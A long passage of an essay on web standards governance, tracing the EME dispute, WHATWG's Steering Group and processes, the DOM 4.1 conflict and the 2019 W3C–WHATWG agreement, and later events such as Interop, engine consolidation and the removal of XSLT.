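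By 2016 all the main browsers supported EME, according to Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a Recommendation or Web Standard*, though the W3C had not yet approved it. By then the dispute was about the conditions on which the W3C should approve it. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to get around DRM, even for some purposes that copyright law allows, so security researchers who looked for flaws in a decryption module could be sued.

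The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that belonged to the W3C, offered to stop opposing EME if members promised not to sue under such laws unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. Hickson and two other WHATWG editors, Simon Pieters and van Kesteren, supported the idea in a post titled *DRM and Web security*, arguing that W3C members already made a comparable promise about patents.

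The W3C could not get its members to agree on such a promise. In the W3C's *On EME in HTML5*, Berners-Lee defended EME in February 2017 by arguing that the W3C "does not have any power to forbid anything". If it refused to endorse EME, he argued, browser makers would develop it elsewhere, or studios would move their films to apps that could collect far more information about viewers. This was close to Hickson's "zero power" argument, although Hickson drew a different conclusion about EME. In a reply quoted by a reader, Zak Rogoff of the campaign Defective by Design accepted that a refusal would not end DRM, but thought it would weaken DRM in public opinion and show DRM's supporters that a prominent figure was willing to oppose them.

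In July Berners-Lee decided to approve EME. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) sorted the objections into seven groups. He overruled the demand for a legal promise because only a minority of members had asked for it. He also overruled objections about the undefined modules and the archiving of films. He considered the other four groups answered, in two cases after asking the editors to clarify the text.

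EFF appealed, arguing that the W3C had never asked its members to decide on the promise (EFF 2017). This was the first appeal against the Director in the W3C's history. It led to a vote in which members supported his decision by 108 to 57, with 20 abstentions. Fewer than half of the more than 400 members took part. The W3C published EME as a Recommendation on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day, saying that a core of EME's supporters had been able to impose their will on the W3C.

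This is hard to accept in full, because most of those who voted supported the decision, and browser makers had only a handful of the 108 votes. Film studios, record companies and streaming services wanted EME too. Browser makers' main advantage was that they had shipped EME without waiting for approval. Members could withhold the W3C's endorsement, but they could not take EME out of browsers. EFF thought the W3C could demand something in return for its endorsement, which came with patent licences, staff time and moral authority. Berners-Lee thought EME gave the W3C too little leverage for that. Still, EME's supporters spent five years seeking the endorsement, so they must have valued it somewhat.

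Critics still influenced EME through the W3C's process. Jaffe argued in W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate* that they had improved the specification's security, privacy and accessibility. For example, the specification forbids decryption modules from communicating over the network on their own. But the critics could not get the large companies to accept a legal obligation.

### Why WHATWG adopted formal rules

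In 2017 browser makers used WHATWG's text, but Microsoft still did not take part fully. WHATWG had no formal patent policy until April 2012, when it adopted one by forming a Community Group at the W3C. Contributors to such a group license the patents that cover their own contributions, but they license patents on the rest of the specification only if they choose to sign a further agreement. A company could so contribute one feature without licensing its patents on another.

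Engineers and lawyers from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla spent about a year working on a new arrangement, which they announced in December 2017. WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* conceded that without all the engine makers, the group "was only partially meeting its goals". In a message quoted by Hågensen (2017), Van Kesteren wrote that because of the changes Microsoft "now feels comfortable to participate".

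The new patent policy most likely persuaded Microsoft, though Van Kesteren did not say which change had done so. Ten years earlier, Microsoft's Chris Wilson had objected that WHATWG's draft lacked patent commitments. The policy also took the most legal work, and the companies needed someone with the authority to enforce it. Until then WHATWG had only its editors and the small group of invited members, who could in theory replace an editor.

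### The Steering Group Agreement

The four companies signed WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) at the end of November 2017. They became the Steering Group, which has "final say in all matters regarding the WHATWG". Its mission is to get the leading browser engines to implement WHATWG's standards in compatible ways. Each company appoints one representative, and companies under the same ownership count as one member.

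The group must have between three and seven members. To join, an organisation must develop one of the "core end-to-end integrated web browser platform engines", distribute it widely and have the agreement of every existing member. WHATWG explained that it might invite the maker of a new engine that gained significant "mindshare and market share". The engine requirement excludes website owners, accessibility groups and companies that build a browser on someone else's engine. Opera, which helped to found WHATWG, no longer qualified because it had given up its own engine in 2013 and adopted Google's.

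A member does not lose its seat automatically. Microsoft still has one, although its Edge browser has used Google's engine since 2020. WHATWG still lists the same four companies. Wilson now represents Google, and Tantek Çelik, who spoke for Microsoft at the 2004 workshop, represents Mozilla.

The number of companies that must agree depends on the decision.

| Decision | Agreement needed among four members |
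|---|---|
| Admit a member, amend the agreement, or change WHATWG's principles or legal structure | All four |
| Remove a member | The other three |
| Anything else, if a member requests a vote | Three |

The last row reflects a two-thirds requirement, which two votes out of four would not meet. A single company can thus stop a rival from joining, but it takes two to block an ordinary decision. The companies expected to vote rarely. A proposal normally passes if its supporters have made it visible, people have had a chance to object, and nobody has kept up a substantive objection.

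The members owe no fiduciary duty to one another or to WHATWG's contributors, which means they have no legal obligation to put those parties' interests first. Apple's representative can therefore vote for what suits Apple, even if it harms the web developers who take part. A contributor who thought the Steering Group had favoured its own members would have little basis in the agreement to sue. The agreement also broadly excludes the companies' liability and, if a court rejects that exclusion, caps their liability at 100 dollars.

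Competitors who jointly decide how their products will work can break competition law, and the antitrust clause is meant to reduce this risk. Participants remain free to join rival organisations and develop competing technology. Each is responsible for following competition law, and they should not discuss sensitive commercial information, such as prices or business plans, in ways it forbids. The companies also promise not to reject a qualified applicant for an anticompetitive purpose, but the existing members decide who qualifies, and the agreement provides for no outside review. An applicant that suspected unfair treatment would have to persuade a court or a competition authority.

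A company can leave by giving written notice, but it cannot withdraw promises it has already made. The agreement ends if the group has fewer than three members for 70 days in a row. Work on the standards could then continue under another structure or without one. WHATWG publishes its standards under a licence that lets anyone copy and change them, provided they credit WHATWG. Critics can therefore fork the standards, but they would have to get browser makers to follow their version.

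### How a change gets into the standard

Most contributors never deal with the Steering Group. WHATWG's *Workstream Policy* divides the work into workstreams, each of which normally maintains one Living Standard under an editor appointed by the Steering Group. A typical new feature in HTML goes through these steps:

1. Someone proposes it in public. Anyone may do so without paying a fee, but before contributing more than a trivial correction they must sign an agreement that covers patents. People who work in web technology need their employer to sign.
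2. The editor judges whether browser makers will build it. WHATWG uses a checklist for changes to HTML, which asks for at least two interested implementers "and none opposed".
3. Contributors write tests for the feature and file bug reports with the developers of Chromium, Gecko and WebKit, so that each engine's developers know what to change.
4. The editor adds the text, which becomes part of the Living Standard immediately.
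5. About every six months, the editor publishes a Review Draft, a snapshot that companies check against their patents.

van Kesteren, in *Working mode*, named the requirements for tests and implementer support as the biggest change since 2004. Hickson had learned the need for implementer support by experience. He told HTML5 Doctor that he had spent years on XBL2, a specification for reusable page components, which had gone "precisely nowhere" because browser makers did not want to build it. By the time of that interview he kept a list of browser makers' requests and specified only those that several of them supported.

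The second step turns the veto of 2009 into a written rule, under which Apple's opposition would still have kept out Ogg Theora. An objection from a web developer or a disabled user does not count in the same way. The editor must respond to a participant's substantive objection and is supposed to resolve it before changing the text, but can decide how.

A dissatisfied participant can appeal, but must first describe the problem in public, suggest a solution and try to settle the matter with the editor. If that fails, they can send a summary to the Steering Group, which may ask others for comments before it decides "in its sole discretion". The group can overrule or remove the editor. Jim Ley had no such right of appeal in 2004. But the people who hear the appeal work for the browser makers, and a critic of those companies cannot appeal to anyone else within WHATWG.

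While an appeal is pending, the editor must mark the disputed text "Objection Pending". The text stays in the Living Standard but does not go into the next Review Draft. This matters because the patent policy has two levels of commitment. Singer (2019) of Apple pointed out that all contributors make a commitment about patents covering their own contributions, while workstream participants make a further commitment about Review Drafts. After each Review Draft, participants have a limited time to name any patents they want to exclude. The editor then marks the affected text to alert readers.

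By introducing Review Drafts, WHATWG partly accepted Carr's 2012 argument that patent licensing requires snapshots. It did not ask browser makers to build from the drafts, and it told developers to keep using the Living Standard. WHATWG published the first five drafts in 2018, which Denicola announced in *First set of Review Drafts published*.

The W3C recognised several of its own ideas in the new rules. Its *WHATWG Working Mode Changes* said the W3C was "flattered" and listed the royalty-free patent policy and the Review Drafts among the features the two organisations now shared. A reader replied that WHATWG wanted to make the W3C irrelevant, and told the W3C to stop "kowtowing". The W3C answered that it took the Steering Group's offer of partnership at face value. But it was still developing its own versions of HTML and the DOM, and in 2018 the browser makers formally objected to its DOM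 4.1.

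## The DOM 4.1 dispute and the 2019 agreement

By 2018 the W3C and WHATWG each had a specification for the DOM, and the W3C's next version, DOM 4.1, was a fork of WHATWG's text. In February Xue (2018) asked the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), a small panel that checks specifications for design problems, to review DOM 4.1. Xue wrote that the W3C's main goal was to document what browsers already implemented compatibly, and that a secondary goal was to minimise incompatibility with WHATWG's work.

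The W3C's Web Platform Working Group then proposed to advance DOM 4.1 to Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which the W3C invites companies to implement a specification. Charles McCathieNevile, who now signed himself Chaals Nevile, ran the consultation. He had taken part in the Web SQL dispute while at Opera. On 18 March, Nevile (2018) gave participants a week to respond. He asked supporters to click a thumbs-up on the proposal and opponents to explain why they objected, and said he would count silence as acceptance. He also reported that an earlier call for wide review had turned up no new issues.

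In April all four members of WHATWG's Steering Group (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) objected.

### Why the browser makers objected

In *Google Formal Objection to CR Transition of DOM4.1*, Google's representative wrote that Chrome would not implement DOM 4.1 in its current state and that Google knew of no other engine that would. Chrome followed WHATWG's text, which differed from the W3C's in several places, including event dispatch (the rules for which scripts a browser runs in response to a click, and in what order), the way scripts move through the page's tree, and custom elements, which are tags that page authors define.

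DOM 4.1 was supposed to describe existing browsers, so Chrome presumably already did much of what it required. Google's refusal therefore mattered mostly where the texts differed. In those places, though, DOM 4.1 described behavior that Chrome did not have and Google did not intend to build.

The tests had the same problem. The working group's charter called for a complete test suite before the specification advanced, but the group was using tests written for WHATWG's DOM. Google pointed to tests involving keyboard and touch events that did not match DOM 4.1's specification of those events. A browser that followed DOM 4.1 exactly could fail tests meant to prove it conformed.

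In Apple's objection, Maciej Stachowiak accused the group of breaking its own charter and the W3C's process. Lifehacker Australia quotes him pointing out that DOM 4.1 could not leave the Candidate Recommendation stage. At that stage, a W3C group could normally remove a feature only if it had marked it "at risk" beforehand, and this group had not marked any. So it would have needed browser makers to implement everything in the document, which none of them intended to do.

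David Baron of Mozilla was more concerned about newcomers. People discussed and corrected the DOM specification at WHATWG, but a newcomer who found the W3C's version might spend time improving a text that browser makers did not use. Baron would have found the fork easier to understand if the W3C had labelled it as one and explained how its goals differed from WHATWG's. He thought the W3C had presumed it was the legitimate place for the work. Xue did give aims for DOM 4.1 in the request to the TAG, but WHATWG shared one of them, documenting what browsers do, so that aim was not a reason for a second document.

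Google also argued that the proposal had too little support. It counted 14 votes in favour and 12 against. It also counted six written statements of dissent and only one written argument in support, which came from W3C management rather than a member of the working group. The vote count comes only from Google, and probably refers to thumbs up and thumbs down on the proposal, since Nevile had asked people to reply that way. If so, it was a show of opinion like the straw polls of 2004, not a ballot of the W3C's members. Even so, 14 to 12 was far from consensus as the W3C defined it.

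### Four companies and several hundred members

The group's chairs had already answered some of this by arguing that the W3C had approved a charter that included the work, so the group was entitled to proceed. Google replied that circumstances had changed since then, and that the timing was particularly bad because there was now a chance to end the duplication. The W3C and WHATWG had been discussing a partnership since December 2017, so the dispute over DOM 4.1 did not start the talks that led to the 2019 agreement.

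The W3C's supporters also had an argument about representation. The browser makers were four of the W3C's more than 400 members, and its rules did not give an objector a veto. After the 2019 agreement, a user of a web publishing forum wrote in *W3C lost* (colak, 2019) that the W3C had members around the world and gave everybody a voice, and contrasted this with what he called a Silicon Valley oligarchy at WHATWG. Changes to the DOM affect everyone who writes scripts for web pages, and most of them do not work for a browser maker.

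This is a good reason for browser makers to listen to other people, but a weak one for publishing DOM 4.1. Fourteen votes were no more representative of 400 members than four companies were. Hickson also doubted that the W3C represented the public. He told The Register that the W3C depended on large fees from large companies and that its main goal was to keep them paying, as quoted by a forum user called robzilla in the thread *Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla kick W3C nerds to the curb* (2018). That was unkind to an organisation with many small members, though the copy-protection dispute had given him some grounds for it.

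Support from more members would not have saved DOM 4.1, because the browser makers the W3C needed had rejected it. Encrypted Media Extensions was already in the main browsers when members approved it in 2017, whereas the W3C sought approval for DOM 4.1 before browsers had adopted it. The Register reported that the four makers' combined browser share was above 90 per cent by some measures, on both mobile phones and desktop computers.

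Nevile took Google's technical complaints seriously enough to check them. W3C's *Weekly github digest (Web Platform WG specs)* for 17 April lists new tasks under his name to compare DOM 4.1 with browsers on event dispatch, ranges, tree traversal and Shadow DOM, which lets part of a page have its own tree. Ideally, a group whose main aim was to document browsers would have made these comparisons before proposing to advance the text. Someone else filed a request to delete the W3C's DOM specification as obsolete, and that request was closed within the week.

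In July the TAG, the W3C's own architecture panel, chose to review the "canonical version" at WHATWG and put off any action on the W3C's text, according to a message from cynthia (2018). It had in effect sided with the browser makers. In its September review, the TAG called WHATWG's DOM sound, and Leithead (2018) added that significant changes would be impossible even if it had major problems. That same month the W3C announced that it would not advance any specification under negotiation with WHATWG while talks continued.

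### What the right to fork was worth

WHATWG's licence allowed the W3C to publish DOM 4.1, but a copied specification is much less useful than copied software. When Google derived its Blink engine from Apple's WebKit, it had a working engine on the first day and Chrome's users to run it. After forking the DOM specification, the W3C still had to persuade browser makers to implement its version.

Probably almost no visitors had browsers that supported DOM 4.1 where it differed from WHATWG's text. Under the earlier coordination game, no improvement to the DOM could have made up for that. WHATWG's founders had few users in 2004, but they could at least put their ideas into their own browsers.

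A fork also takes work to maintain. On 3 April, while the DOM proposal was still open, six people joined a call about the W3C's version of HTML. W3C's *HTML Editors' Call* (2018) records that they were about to merge a large section on custom elements from another W3C specification. Asked whether anyone was checking that the material was current, Nevile said the checking was "spotty". The editors trusted two public reference sites, MDN and Can I Use, when the two agreed, though they knew that agreement didn't guarantee accuracy and that they would have to test. WHATWG's editors could ask the engine developers who were building the feature.

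The right probably gave the W3C something to bargain with. As long as the W3C kept publishing its own versions, newcomers would keep finding the wrong text, and the browser makers disliked this enough to object formally. In the agreement that followed, the W3C gave up its separate versions and got joint copyright, its logo on the finished standards and a procedure for disputes. The right would also be valuable if browser makers ever fell out with WHATWG, because they could take the text with them and implement it in their own engines.

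### The May 2019 memorandum

The W3C told its members on 5 April 2019 that its Director intended to sign an agreement, and the two organisations signed it on 28 May. Their stated reason, in the memorandum published by the W3C (2019), was the high cost of letting specifications diverge and of having parts of the community work on different documents.

WHATWG develops HTML and the DOM under its own Living Standard process. The W3C agreed to propose a new HTML Working Group to its members. This group collects problems and suggestions from the W3C's community and takes them to WHATWG, but does not write a specification. The W3C also agreed to encourage people to contribute directly to WHATWG, under WHATWG's patent policy. Browser makers had needed the W3C's patent promises in 2007 but no longer did, and the W3C agreed to rely on both organisations' patent policies when it endorsed a text.

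The HTML Working Group can propose a WHATWG Review Draft as a W3C Recommendation if its participants agree and it can show the Director that the text has been widely reviewed and the issues raised have been addressed. The draft then goes through the W3C's usual stages, including a review by the members. WHATWG adds the W3C's endorsement and logo to the draft itself, so there is no separate W3C copy that could diverge from it. The W3C expected to complete this process at least once a year but had no obligation to endorse every draft.

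The two organisations also had to reconcile different requirements for accepting a feature. WHATWG accepts one once browser makers commit to building it, while the W3C requires working implementations. They agreed to use margin notes that show which browsers support each feature, based on data from an outside source such as Can I Use. In the W3C's Recommendation, any feature without two implementations is only informative, meaning that nobody has to follow it. A feature that only Chrome supported could therefore be required by the Living Standard but only informative in the Recommendation, even though the text was identical. Features without two implementations are automatically treated as at risk at the Candidate stage, which removes the problem that Stachowiak had found in DOM 4.1.

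The W3C dropped its plans for HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1. It also stopped publishing separate versions of material that belonged to WHATWG's HTML, such as web storage, web workers (scripts that run in the background) and the drawing commands for `<canvas>`, and of a few specifications outside HTML and the DOM, including those for notifications and text encoding. The W3C would mark its old Recommendations as superseded, and its other specifications would cite the Living Standard when they relied on HTML or the DOM. The W3C now directs readers to WHATWG's HTML as the current standard and says it makes all earlier HTML specifications obsolete.

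The W3C had argued for years that some users need a fixed text, and the agreement provided one in the form of endorsed Review Drafts. The W3C could submit those drafts to the international standards body ISO/IEC under a different licence if it gave the Steering Group 30 days' notice. It needed the Steering Group's consent for any other change of licence.

### How the two sides settle disputes

If someone at the W3C has an objection that WHATWG's editor will not accept, the two sides have agreed to go through these steps in order:

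1. The HTML Working Group explains the concern to WHATWG's editors, and explains WHATWG's decision to the people who raised it.
2. The group takes the disagreement to WHATWG's Steering Group.
3. The group looks for a solution that leaves the main text alone, such as a separate extension specification or advice that nobody is required to follow.
4. Either side, or the objector, may ask the TAG for technical advice, which is not binding.
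5. The W3C's Director, whose role in objections has since passed to the W3C Council, considers the record. If the Director overrules the objection, the W3C goes on to endorse the draft. If the Director upholds it, the Director or the TAG may return to the Steering Group with new arguments.
6. The W3C may decline to endorse that draft and wait for the next, or endorse it with a companion document.
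7. If W3C management and the Steering Group still cannot agree, the W3C may publish a Recommendation that differs from WHATWG's text, and WHATWG may then end the agreement.

None of these steps lets the W3C change the Living Standard. The Director can uphold an objection, but the Steering Group can then refuse it again. The W3C can withhold its endorsement, and the value of doing so depends on how much browser makers and others want a Recommendation.

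The third step has been used for ruby, the small text beside Chinese or Japanese characters that shows how to pronounce them. W3C's *Internationalization Working Group Charter* includes an HTML specification for ruby that the W3C develops as an extension, by agreement with WHATWG. This lets the W3C keep working on a feature that matters a great deal to some readers without publishing a rival version of HTML. The W3C still needs implementers, and parts of the ruby specification do not yet have a second one.

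### Forking and the binding terms

WHATWG's copyright licence already gave the W3C the right to publish a differing version, but the memorandum set consequences for using that right. If the W3C published a specification copied from an active WHATWG standard without agreement, WHATWG could end the arrangement, and the W3C would lose its share of the copyright in later Review Drafts. The W3C could likewise end the arrangement if WHATWG copied one of its active specifications. Both sides also reserved the right to criticise each other for such copying.

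Most of the memorandum is not legally binding. The W3C and WHATWG described the plan for HTML and the DOM, the endorsement procedure, the dispute steps and the rules on forking as a voluntary statement of intent. The binding terms cover matters such as liability, governing law and termination. Either side may leave for any reason on nine months' notice. The memorandum caps liability for direct damages at 1,000 dollars in total, so a party that left abruptly would risk little in court. The W3C must keep WHATWG's copyright notice on joint drafts, and on anything derived from them, even after the agreement ends.

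The arrangement therefore lasts only while both sides prefer it. If the W3C left, it would go back to publishing texts that no engine follows, which is a stronger deterrent than 1,000 dollars. WHATWG has less at stake because it would keep the editors, the engines and its own patent policy, though it would lose the W3C's endorsement and might face a competing version again.

### The 2021 update

Two years later the organisations extended the agreement. In the update that the W3C (2021) published in June 2021, it transferred six more specifications to WHATWG:

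- Web IDL, the notation in which specification authors define the commands that scripts can use
- HTML Media Capture, which lets a form field open a phone's camera or microphone
- Worklets, small scripts that run alongside the browser's own drawing or sound processing
- Resource Hints and Preload, two ways for a page to tell the browser what it will need soon
- Media Playback Quality, which reports how smoothly a video is playing

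WHATWG was to fold five of the six specifications into its HTML and DOM standards, so that a developer could find an element and its behaviour in the same document. Web IDL remained separate. Its transfer was more sensitive because many W3C groups use it to write their own specifications. Its editors promised to deal with those groups' problems and the corrections they proposed.

The update also brought Web IDL and Fetch under the dispute procedure. Fetch, WHATWG's standard for how browsers request files, had succeeded an earlier W3C specification. The W3C may endorse both as Recommendations but does not have to. Either side can end the update on nine months' notice, the same period as in the original memorandum, but the update also allows a party to withdraw from it for particular specifications and keep the rest.

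WHATWG also made a concession on participation. People who could not sign its contributor agreement, for themselves or for an employer, could now ask for an invitation to take part.

The charter of the Web Platform Working Group, which had proposed DOM 4.1, expired in 2019, and other groups took over its work. Xueyuan Jia of the W3C later announced the group's closure and described the move of Web IDL as closing the loop.

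### Whether the W3C ceded HTML

The W3C kept most of its work. In reply to a critic, it pointed to more than 300 specifications, including SVG, CSS (which controls how pages look), and standards for payments and security. Its groups for accessibility, privacy and the world's languages still review HTML. It may also still write extensions to the language, and WHATWG agreed to help define where these extensions attach. The two organisations continued to share one set of browser tests. But when an accessibility reviewer asks for a change to HTML itself, an editor appointed by the browser makers now decides.

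Catalin Cimpanu of ZDNet wrote in *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards* that the W3C had handed "full control back to browser vendors" and had no power to regulate web standards without them. He was mostly right about the W3C's power but wrong about the procedure. He expected the W3C to write recommendations containing the features its members needed, and WHATWG to choose from them. Under the memorandum, W3C Recommendations for HTML are WHATWG drafts that the W3C has endorsed.

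In 2019 the W3C, which had published its own HTML since 1997, agreed to stop and let WHATWG's editors decide what the standard contains. It ceded the text of the standard, though it had never controlled browsers. Laurie Voss, quoted in *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019), thought the W3C had lost HTML many years earlier and was now admitting it. I agree about browser engines, but until the agreement the W3C could still give page authors different guidance from WHATWG's, as it did on `<main>`, and it gave up that practice in 2019 as well.

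Voss did not see a big problem with the four major browser makers deciding what the web could do, as long as they were roughly equally powerful. By then, Microsoft was testing a version of Edge built on Google's engine.

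## Results of browser-maker control since 2019

A web standard is supposed to make browsers behave alike, and browser makers have done well at this since 2019. They have been worse at listening to outsiders, and fewer of them now have their own engine.

### Compatibility between browsers

Browser makers measure compatibility with Web Platform Tests, a large shared collection of small test pages. Each test checks one behaviour against the specification. For example, a test can give a browser the earlier line in which the bold text closes before the italic text inside it, and check that the resulting tree has two italic elements.

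Since 2021 a group of companies has chosen some of these tests each year and worked to pass them. The group called the project Compat 2021 and renamed it Interop in 2022, according to Willison. Its current members are Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Igalia, a consultancy that works on browser engines. Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* explains that the group looks for features with a fairly stable standard and good tests. It then weighs what web developers want, judging by surveys and bug reports, against the amount of work its members can take on. For 2026 the group received more than 150 proposals and combined 33 of them into 20 focus areas.

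The overall Interop score counts a test only if all four major browsers pass it. At the start of 2025, the score was 25 for released versions and 29 for experimental versions, which are some months ahead. The table uses Mozilla's results for the released browsers and results from WebKit's *Interop 2025* for the experimental ones.

| End of 2025 | Released versions | Experimental versions |
|---|---|---|
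| Chrome | 99 | 99 |
| Edge | 98 | 99 |
| Firefox | 99 | 99 |
| Safari | 98 | 99 |
| All four together | 95 | 97 |

Firefox had started the year at 46, and the experimental Safari at 43. The combined score is lower than any single browser's because the browsers fail different tests. If four browsers each failed a different 1 per cent of the tests, only 96 per cent would pass in all four.

Scores from different years do not show a trend, because the group picks a new set of tests each year and favours features that do not yet work everywhere. The rise from 25 to 95 shows that browser makers finished nearly all the work they had chosen for 2025, not how compatible the web is as a whole.

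WHATWG deserves only part of the credit. Two of the features that became widely available in 2025, the Navigation API and URLPattern, are in WHATWG standards. But many of the others belong to CSS, which the W3C still develops, and Interop is separate from both organisations. The same companies cooperated about equally well on both sets of standards, so their willingness to do the work probably mattered more than which organisation published the text. The 2019 agreement still helped by ending the mismatch between the W3C's version of the DOM and the shared tests.

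High test scores can also hide differences between browsers. In Mozilla's post, Jake Archibald reported that a browser could do well on the tests for the Navigation API and for CSS anchor positioning, which attaches a menu or tooltip to another part of the page, and still behave differently from its rivals. Some tests were missing, and others contradicted the specification, usually because someone had written them to match one browser. Before he joined Mozilla, Archibald had tried anchor positioning when only Chrome and Safari offered it, and even simple uses gave "wildly inconsistent" results. Mozilla found many of the faults while building the features for Firefox, though they could have been found without a third browser. It delayed both features while its developers reported the problems, and the specifications and tests improved as a result.

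Interop's members know least about how well browsers serve disabled people. Screen readers rely on an accessibility tree, a version of the page that the browser builds for them. The members want every browser to build the same tree from the same page, but they do not yet have the tools to test this properly. They investigated the problem in 2025 and are continuing in 2026. Shelley Powers worried in 2009 that a veto for browser makers would leave accessibility experts without a say, and we cannot tell from the Interop scores whether she was right.

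### The W3C's review of finished drafts

Under the 2019 memorandum, the W3C can endorse WHATWG's Review Drafts as Recommendations. The W3C started with the DOM draft of June 2019. On 8 August, Watson (2019), writing for the W3C's HTML Working Group, asked for reviews by the end of October, with problems reported directly to WHATWG. The group hoped to move the DOM draft to the Candidate stage soon after early November. It planned to endorse every second Review Draft, about one a year.

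Wu (2020) reported that the W3C published the draft as a Recommendation on 3 November 2020, more than sixteen months after WHATWG had taken the snapshot. Two weeks later, the working group asked the W3C's community to review another year of changes, in a newer draft that WHATWG had published in June. The W3C also endorsed a draft of HTML, and van Kesteren thanked the W3C's community for cooperating in *Update from the Steering Group*.

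The next DOM draft, from June 2021, shows how little such a review could change. On 20 July the working group asked the TAG, the W3C's architecture panel, to review it, and planned to make it a Recommendation in September. According to W3C TAG's *Pre-CR review* (2021), Lea Verou and a colleague replied on 9 December with four questions. They could not find out, for example, what the draft meant by a "precustomized" state for custom elements or how an element got into it. Van Kesteren answered the next day that most of these points needed only a note in the text, and asked the TAG to file them with WHATWG.

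The TAG did not return to the subject until February 2023. Verou apologised for the delay and wrote that the draft looked good overall. She added that browsers had already widely implemented the changes, so reviewing so much at once took a lot of work when it was "too late for the effort to make a meaningful difference". The TAG asked to see individual features earlier instead, and a member copied its questions to WHATWG's list of issues.

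The TAG made this worse by taking nearly five months to ask its first question. But even a faster reply would have come too late for objections to the design, because a Review Draft contains only text that WHATWG has already accepted.

It is unclear whether the W3C still endorses Review Drafts.

### Fewer engines

In February 2013 Opera announced that it would give up its own engine, Presto, and build its browser from Chromium, which then used Apple's WebKit. Two months later Google split Blink off from WebKit, and Opera switched to Blink as well. In December 2018 Microsoft announced that it would also build Edge from Chromium, because it wanted Edge to work with the many websites whose developers tested mainly in Chrome. It released the new version in January 2020.

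HTML5's parsing rules made one part of a browser engine easier to build, but browser makers keep adding features that their competitors have to match. Mozilla said it had committed to more work for Interop 2026 than the other browser makers, even though it has the only engine "that isn't owned by billionaires".

Only three major browser engines remain: Google's Blink, Apple's WebKit and Mozilla's Gecko. In 2025, browsers built on Blink accounted for somewhat more than three-quarters of worldwide use, Safari for about a sixth, and Firefox for between 2 and 3 per cent, according to StatCounter. These figures slightly overstate Blink's share because they count Chrome on the iPhone as a Blink browser, though it generally uses WebKit. Apple long required every iPhone browser to use WebKit and has relaxed the rule only in some places.

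Having fewer browser engines weakens WHATWG's requirement that at least two implementers support a new feature and none oppose it. If WHATWG counted Google and Microsoft separately, a feature could qualify even though only their shared engine had built it. The W3C had a similar problem with Web SQL, because every implementation used SQLite. If WHATWG counts engines instead, Google needs the support of Apple or Mozilla, and either can still block a feature by opposing it.

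But a feature kept out of the standard can still ship in Chrome. In the earlier coordination game, if 75 per cent of users have Blink, page authors gain from using any feature that makes a page more than a third better, even if it has no fallback and Apple and Mozilla both refuse to build it. Mozilla still has its formal veto, but it has lost most of the users who made that veto effective in 2009. With 2.5 per cent of users, Firefox could by itself block only a feature that improved a page by less than about 3 per cent.

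The rough equality between browser makers that reassured Laurie Voss in 2019 no longer exists.

### The removal of XSLT

XSLT is an XML language that the W3C developed in the 1990s. It turns one document into another, so a site can publish plain XML and let the browser convert it into a readable web page. Some sites used it to make news feeds readable for people who clicked on them, and others used it for sitemaps, the lists of pages that sites publish for search engines. Browsers support version 1.0, from 1999, and never adopted later versions.

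Browser makers discussed removing XSLT at least twice in the 2010s. Meyer (2025), in *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT*, found that someone from Mozilla later raised the idea in one of WHATWG's regular calls. Mason Freed of Google then opened a public discussion on 1 August 2025, and members of the Mozilla and WebKit teams gave the removal mostly tentative support. Many people nevertheless believed that Google had made the decision by itself.

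Freed set out the case in October. Chrome processed XSLT with libxslt, an old library written in C, a language in which small memory mistakes can let an attacker run code on a visitor's computer. The library had no maintainer for about six months of 2025, and XSLT had been the source of several recent, well-publicised attacks. All Chrome users were exposed to this risk, although hardly any pages used XSLT.

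The figures in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Freed, 2025) only partly support Freed's argument about usage. Scripts called XSLT on about 0.05 per cent of page loads, fifty times the level at which Chrome's developers normally consider a removal safe. The other way to call XSLT, a line at the top of an XML file that points to a stylesheet, was near that level, at 0.001 per cent.

Most sites that used XSLT seemed to work without it. Freed estimated that about 25 per cent visibly broke, and that a replacement script he wrote fixed 82 per cent of those when the owner added a single line to the page. If every owner did so, about 4.5 per cent of the sites that used XSLT would stay broken. But abandoned sites have nobody to add the line, so closer to 25 per cent of them would stay broken unless visitors installed a browser extension that Freed also offered.

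Norm Tovey-Walsh of Saxonica, which makes XSLT software, objected mainly that removing XSLT from browsers would break thousands of Saxonica's own pages and perhaps tens of thousands of others, including some whose authors had died (*Removing XSLT from the browser*, 2025). He did not dispute that there were technical and economic arguments for removal, but thought they left out the web's value as something people could rely on. A commenter on Meyer's post added that Google would hear little about such damage because people rarely file bug reports about twenty-year-old pages.

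Removing XSLT also caused problems for device makers. In March, Kharichev (2026) told Chromium's developers in *Request to retain XSLT support due to telecom CPE architecture* that his company's user interfaces relied entirely on XML and XSLT. The telecom equipment in its customers' homes could not simply be upgraded. Freed was sympathetic and offered to help, but Google kept to its schedule for removing XSLT.

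Some critics suggested alternatives. In a WHATWG discussion copied in webengadget's *What is the issue with the HTML Standard?*, one asked whether browser makers could share a single implementation of XSLT 3.0. He had tried to build a blogging system on XSLT but had given up on version 1.0 because of its limits and bugs, so he suspected that browser makers' neglect was part of the reason few people used XSLT. His suspicion is plausible, but his proposal would have meant asking browser makers to invest in a feature they wanted to stop maintaining.

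Others asked why Chrome could not load Freed's replacement script automatically on old pages. Chris Harrelson of Google replied that building it in and maintaining it would be much harder than it seemed. He did not give the technical reasons, which is unfortunate because this was the only proposal that would have protected abandoned pages without keeping the dangerous library. When asked whether Google would restore XSLT if a safer version became available, Freed said that was not the plan.

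The argument became personal, and WHATWG locked the first discussion. A critic complained that Google was locking threads to silence opposition, and Freed (2025) denied doing so himself. Meyer, who took no position on the removal, thought much of the anger came from a process that outsiders could not follow. The public took the opening of an issue for a decision, while WHATWG's contributors knew it was a first step.

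The public was wrong about the procedure but nearly right about the outcome. On 24 October Freed listed the developers of Gecko and WebKit as in favour of removing XSLT and web developers as against it. By then WHATWG had moved the proposal to stage 3 of its process, which he took as a sign of broad agreement. He marked review by the TAG as "Not applicable". Five days later the panel that approves such changes for Chromium accepted the plan, but asked him to switch XSLT off sooner in test versions to find sites that broke.

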